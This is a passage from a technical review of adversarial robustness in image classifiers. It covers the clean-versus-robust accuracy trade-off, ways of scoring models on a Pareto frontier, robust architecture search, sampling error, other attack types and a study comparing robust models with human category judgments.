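To see what determines this number for a small budget ε, let $H$ be the curvature of the clean loss at $\theta^*$. Let $\Phi$ be the change in the gradient with respect to the weights, per unit of budget, when every image moves in its most damaging direction. Deng and colleagues prove that the best weights then move by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\Phi$. The clean loss has no slope at its minimum, so only the curvature contributes to the increase:

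$$\Delta(\mathcal{A}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\,\Phi^{T}H^{-1}\Phi .$$

For a model with a single weight, $H=4$, $\Phi=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ give Δ = 0.005. Doubling the budget $\varepsilon$ raises Δ to 0.02, because the drop in clean performance grows with the square of the budget while the budget is small. The proof assumes a single best setting of the weights, with the loss curving upwards in every direction around it. Large networks usually have many settings with almost the same loss, so the formula is at most a rough guide for them.

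For larger budgets, Deng and colleagues studied linear regression with more weights than examples. An ℓ∞ attacker can increase each prediction error by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1$, where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore favours a small $\|\theta\|_1$, as does the LASSO, a standard statistical method. If the true weights $\theta^*$ fit the data exactly, their clean loss is zero and their adversarial loss is $\varepsilon^2\|\theta^*\|_1^2$. The trained model must do at least as well as $\theta^*$ on the weighted objective, so its clean training loss is at most $\xi\varepsilon^2\|\theta^*\|_1^2$. In this setting, the conflict between accuracy and robustness is small when the true answer depends on few inputs.

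The experiments used CIFAR-10, with VGG networks of different depths and widths, a simple convolutional network and a ResNet-50. Larger networks reached higher clean and robust accuracy, but their curves were steeper, so they lost more robust accuracy for the same gain in clean accuracy. Larger attack budgets also made the curves steeper. Deng and colleagues report a more severe trade-off under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2, but their budgets were not equivalent. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.83, almost three times their ℓ2 budget of 0.3.

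VGG-16 and ResNet-50 reached almost the same best robust accuracy despite very different capacities. Deng and colleagues take this as confirmation that architecture matters more than size, but the result doesn't show that, because the two networks also differ in architecture. A large effect of architecture should have made their robust accuracies differ, unless the effect of size happened to cancel it.

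A full curve on ImageNet would take about five adversarial training runs for each architecture. Even two points are useful, and Singh and colleagues report two for ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem. After training at 4/255, the network has 75.9% clean accuracy and 30.4% robust accuracy under a stronger attack at 8/255. Another 25 epochs of training at 8/255 lower clean accuracy to 71.7% and raise robust accuracy to 33.2%. Both points dominate an XCiT-L trained at 8/255 from the start, which has 69.2% clean and 28.7% robust accuracy. The XCiT-L's deficit therefore isn't due only to a different balance between the two accuracies.

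### Reducing the two measures to one score

Search algorithms and league tables often need a single number for each model, but different scores can rank the same models differently. Of the invented models in the first section, A has 82% clean and 30% robust accuracy, B has 79% and 41%, and D has 74% and 52%, so none of these three dominates another.

A model can be scored by subtracting the distortion that Su and colleagues' 2018 fitted frontier predicts at its accuracy from its actual distortion. At 75% accuracy, the ℓ∞ line gives 0.022, so a new model with a distortion of 0.026 scores +0.004. The score is only as reliable as the fit. Above 88.2% accuracy, the line falls below zero, so every classifier scores above the frontier, however fragile it is.

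The formula for a share $q$ of attacked images is a weighted sum whose weights have a clear meaning, but it can never select a model in a dent of the frontier. Suppose the choice is between A, D and a model G with 77% clean and 39% robust accuracy. Neither A nor D dominates G, but the straight line from A to D passes through 43.75% robust accuracy at G's clean accuracy, so for every $q$ either A or D scores higher than G. Yet a user who wants the most robust model with at least 75% clean accuracy should choose G. Deng and colleagues' training objective is also a weighted sum, so it misses dents in a trade-off curve.

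**Hypervolume.** With two measures, the hypervolume of a set of models is the area between a chosen reference point and the frontier. With the reference at 60% clean and 20% robust accuracy, one can add up the area for A, B and D in horizontal strips:

$$(30-20)(82-60) + (41-30)(79-60) + (52-41)(74-60) = 220 + 209 + 154 = 583 .$$

Adding a model F with 80% clean and 45% robust accuracy raises the total to 618, so F contributes 35. The score is a good measure of whether a new design has moved the frontier outward, because a dominated model contributes nothing.

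The contributions of the models at the two ends depend on the reference point. In the set of A, B and D, removing A lowers the total by 30, removing B by 55 and removing D by 154. Moving the reference point to 73% clean and 0% robust accuracy changes these losses to 90, 55 and 11, which reverses the ranking. Setting the reference point to the lowest acceptable accuracies at least gives it a practical meaning.

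**The QUBA score.** Hesse and colleagues proposed QUBA (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy) to rank their 326 models on nine properties. For each property $i$, they subtract the mean $\mu_i$ from the model's value $s_i$, divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and average the results with weights $w_i$:

$$\text{QUBA} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

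A model with a score of 1 is, on weighted average, one standard deviation better than the typical model. The means and standard deviations exclude the top and bottom 10% of models, and the signs of calibration error and parameter count are reversed because lower is better for both.

Hesse and colleagues prefer QUBA to averaging a model's ranks because ranks treat a tiny difference between neighbouring models like a large one and change whenever somebody adds models to the collection. With QUBA, later studies can keep the means and standard deviations fixed. To test how stable these values are, they recalculated them from five random samples of 100 models. The resulting rankings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97.

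The default weights make QUBA a poor guide to adversarial robustness. Accuracy has a weight of 1, while adversarial robustness, robustness to damaged images and robustness to other image styles split a weight of 1 equally. A gain of three standard deviations in adversarial robustness therefore only offsets a loss of one in accuracy. EVA02-B has the highest score, 1.08, and none of the top five models was adversarially trained. Doubling the robustness group's weight raises adversarial robustness from only 5.6% to 9.5% of the total weight.

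The choice of attack could greatly change the ranking. The score uses FGSM and PGD. Suppose AutoAttack replaced them, and relative robustness then had a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.03. An adversarially trained model with a relative robustness of 0.70 would be 22 standard deviations above the mean. Even with a weight of 5.6%, this would add 1.2 to its score, more than EVA02-B's total.

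Any single score lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on another at a rate the user may not accept. A frontier leaves that decision to the user, but it becomes less useful as the number of measures grows. If nine properties were independent, about 258 of 326 models would be on the frontier on average, compared with about six for two properties. Real properties are correlated, so the number would be lower, but some weighting is probably unavoidable with nine. With two or three measures, the frontier is short enough to read, and combining them into one score gains little.

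### Searching for robust architectures

Neural architecture search lets a program propose and test designs. To search for accuracy and robustness together, one can use an evolutionary algorithm such as NSGA-II:

1. Encode each architecture as a list of choices, such as the depth and width of every stage.
2. Measure clean and robust accuracy for a population of architectures.
3. Sort the population into layers. The frontier is the top layer, the frontier of the remaining models is the next, and so on.
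4. Keep the best layers. If a layer doesn't fit completely, prefer models that are far from their neighbours, which keeps the population spread along the frontier.
5. Combine and randomly alter the survivors' choices to make new candidates, then repeat from the second step.

In an invented example with models A to F, the top layer is A, D and F. D dominates E and F dominates B, so B and E form the next layer, and C comes last. The algorithm needs no weights for the two measures and returns a frontier instead of a single best model.

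The main obstacle is the compute needed to measure robust accuracy. An epoch with a two-step attack takes about as much compute as three normal epochs, so Singh and colleagues' short recipe of 50 epochs is equivalent to about 150 normal ones. Training 2,000 candidates this way would take the equivalent of about 300,000 normal epochs on ImageNet.

*HERCULES* (2026), which covers hardware-efficient and robust architecture search, describes several ways to reduce this computation. RobNet takes candidates from a supernet, so they start with shared weights. It fine-tunes each one with adversarial training for only a few epochs and measures its accuracy under attack. REASON also uses a supernet but scores candidates by CLEVER. AdvRush, RNAS and RACL extend DARTS, which mixes all the possible operations in each position and adjusts the mixing weights by gradient descent. RNAS adds a term that compares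 the outputs on clean and attacked images, and RACL adds an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant. WsrNAS searches for networks that resist a range of perturbation sizes.

*ProARD* (2025) measures the clean and robust accuracy of 2,000 sampled architectures, then trains a small network to predict both from an architecture's design choices, which replaces most of the measurements. NSGA-II searches on these predictions, subject to a limit on the number of operations. The attack is 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the usual budget for CIFAR-10. *NERO-Net* (2026) also uses evolution to design robust convolutional networks.

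Every shortcut can mislead the search. A candidate that does well with shared weights may not do well after full training, and an algorithm that tries thousands of candidates tends to select those whose scores are too high by chance. *HERCULES* counts CLEVER's independence from any particular attack as an advantage. But CLEVER relies on gradients, and Goodfellow's staircase example makes it overestimate robustness. A search that maximises CLEVER could therefore favour designs that mask their gradients. Testing the finalists with AutoAttack after full adversarial training would catch many of these errors.

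Robust search has had little visible effect on the ImageNet comparisons discussed here. The 15 small models in Singh and colleagues' comparison are ResNets, ViTs, XCiTs, ConvNeXts and variants of these, and none came from an evolutionary or gradient-based search for robustness. Tang and colleagues' supernet samples and Peng and colleagues' random ResNets did cover ImageNet, but were used to study design choices rather than to find the best network. *HERCULES* also mentions a recent benchmark that lists the clean and robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks from NAS-Bench-201, a standard collection of small architectures. Researchers can use such lists to compare search algorithms without training any networks, but they would still need to test the winning designs on ImageNet.

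### Sampling error

A measured accuracy $p$ on $n$ randomly chosen images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images, 0.7 for 5,000 and 0.2 for the full 50,000. A small lead is therefore weak evidence that one model dominates another.

Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. When the difference is small and the models disagree on a share $d$ of the images, its standard error is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of images. Liu and colleagues' Swin-L leads their ConvNeXt-L by 2.2 points of robust accuracy on 1,000 images. If the two disagree on 15% of the images, the standard error is 1.2 points, so the lead is a little less than two standard errors. At that rate of disagreement,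 a one-point lead would equal two standard errors only with about 6,000 images.

Sampling error can decide whether XCiT-S12 is on the frontier of small models. ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem leads it by 0.36 points of clean accuracy on 5,000 images. With 15% disagreement between the two models, the standard error of that gap is 0.55 points, so XCiT-S12 could easily be the more accurate. Even if the true gap is 0.36 points, XCiT-S12 would come out ahead on nearly four in ten random samples of 1,000 images. ConvNeXt-T's 8.4-point lead in robust accuracy, however, is far too large to be chance. A practical rule is to discard a model when another is clearly better on one measure and not worse on the other by more than sampling error. This rule would exclude XCiT-S12 whichever sample is used.

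Models whose accuracy and robustness both differ by less than the margin of error should stay on the list together. Results also vary between training runs, and testing on more images can't reduce that variation.

### Other attacks and other norms

A frontier applies only to the attack used to measure it. In the table of small models, Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem dominates the version trained with Debenedetti and colleagues' recipe on clean accuracy and ℓ∞ robustness, but it is 7.3 points less robust to ℓ2 attacks and 6.9 points less robust to ℓ1 attacks. Removing the dominated model based on ℓ∞ robustness at 4/255 would therefore discard the better of the two against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. If all four accuracies count, the frontier of the 15 models consists of four with convolutional stems: two ConvNeXt-Ts, a ViT-S and an Isotropic ConvNeXt-S.

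The type of image change matters even more. In the study by Tang and colleagues, ResNeXt-101 was the best of 49 networks on both clean images and the damaged images of ImageNet-C, so it alone forms the frontier for those two measures, but it was not among the top five under AutoAttack. EfficientNet-B4 was the most robust to differences between the programs that decode and resize images. These differences can change a prediction without any attacker.

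*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested how far protection extends beyond the attack used in training. It used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, and counted an image as correct only if the model resisted all five attacks: ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, changes to the JPEG encoding, small spatial distortions and recolouring. A network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks got 0.5% of images right, and one trained against ℓ2 attacks got 12.3%.

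Their alternative limits the attacker by how different two images look. They estimate this difference by passing both images through a convolutional network, normalising the outputs of each layer and taking the Euclidean distance between the two sets of outputs. Adversarial training with this distance raised accuracy against the five attacks to 32.5%. The distance also agreed well with how visible human raters found different kinds of perturbation. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that their perceptual limit nearly contains the ℓp and spatial attacks, so the five attacks were not entirely new to this model. Their strongest attack under the perceptual limit still reduced the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4% accuracy.

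Training a network to resist one kind of image change can also make it less robust to another. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks against PGD attacks of increasing strength on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. Stronger attacks in training made the networks more robust to small local shifts of pixels but less robust to rotations and shifts of the whole image. Sun and colleagues suggest that PGD training makes a network rely more on an object's overall shape, which a rotation changes. They propose a training method that searches for a Pareto frontier over clean accuracy and several kinds of robustness. Their datasets are much smaller than ImageNet, so the size of this trade-off on ImageNet is unknown.

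### Robust models and human categories

A robust classifier might divide images into categories much as people do, since small changes no longer fool it. Reznik and colleagues tested this with images designed to make two robust classifiers disagree. They used four of Liu and colleagues' models (ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L) and gave the two models in each pair different target classes, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the input of an image generator until each classifier assigned a high probability to its target. This produced 1,008 images, and 60 participants chose between the two classes, with each image judged ten times.

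A model's answer matched an individual participant's in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases when the model was one of the pair used to make the image. The majority answer of the other participants matched the individual's in 85.0% to 86.8% of cases. The models' match rate stayed near 50% even on images that all ten participants put in the same class.

The design forces the average over the four models to be 50%, because the two models in a pair always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them matches the participant's choice. A single model could still have scored much higher. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one model's predictions, that model reached about 86%. The result therefore shows that none of the four models was clearly closer to human judgment than the others.

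This limitation doesn't apply to results for models that weren't used to create an image. The 17 other robust models from RobustBench agreed with individual participants in 67.3% of cases on average, while participants agreed with each other in 81.3%. This 14-point gap is too large to be explained by ordinary differences between people. But the images came from a generator and were selected because robust models disagreed about them, so agreement on ordinary photographs could be much higher.

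Models better placed on the frontier did not clearly agree more with human judgment. Across the 17 models, agreement with people had no statistically significant correlation with clean accuracy, robust accuracy under PGD or parameter count, though with so few models only a strong correlation would have been detectable. Adversarial training requires the label to stay the same only within the perturbation budget around each training image, but the test images could be far from any photograph.
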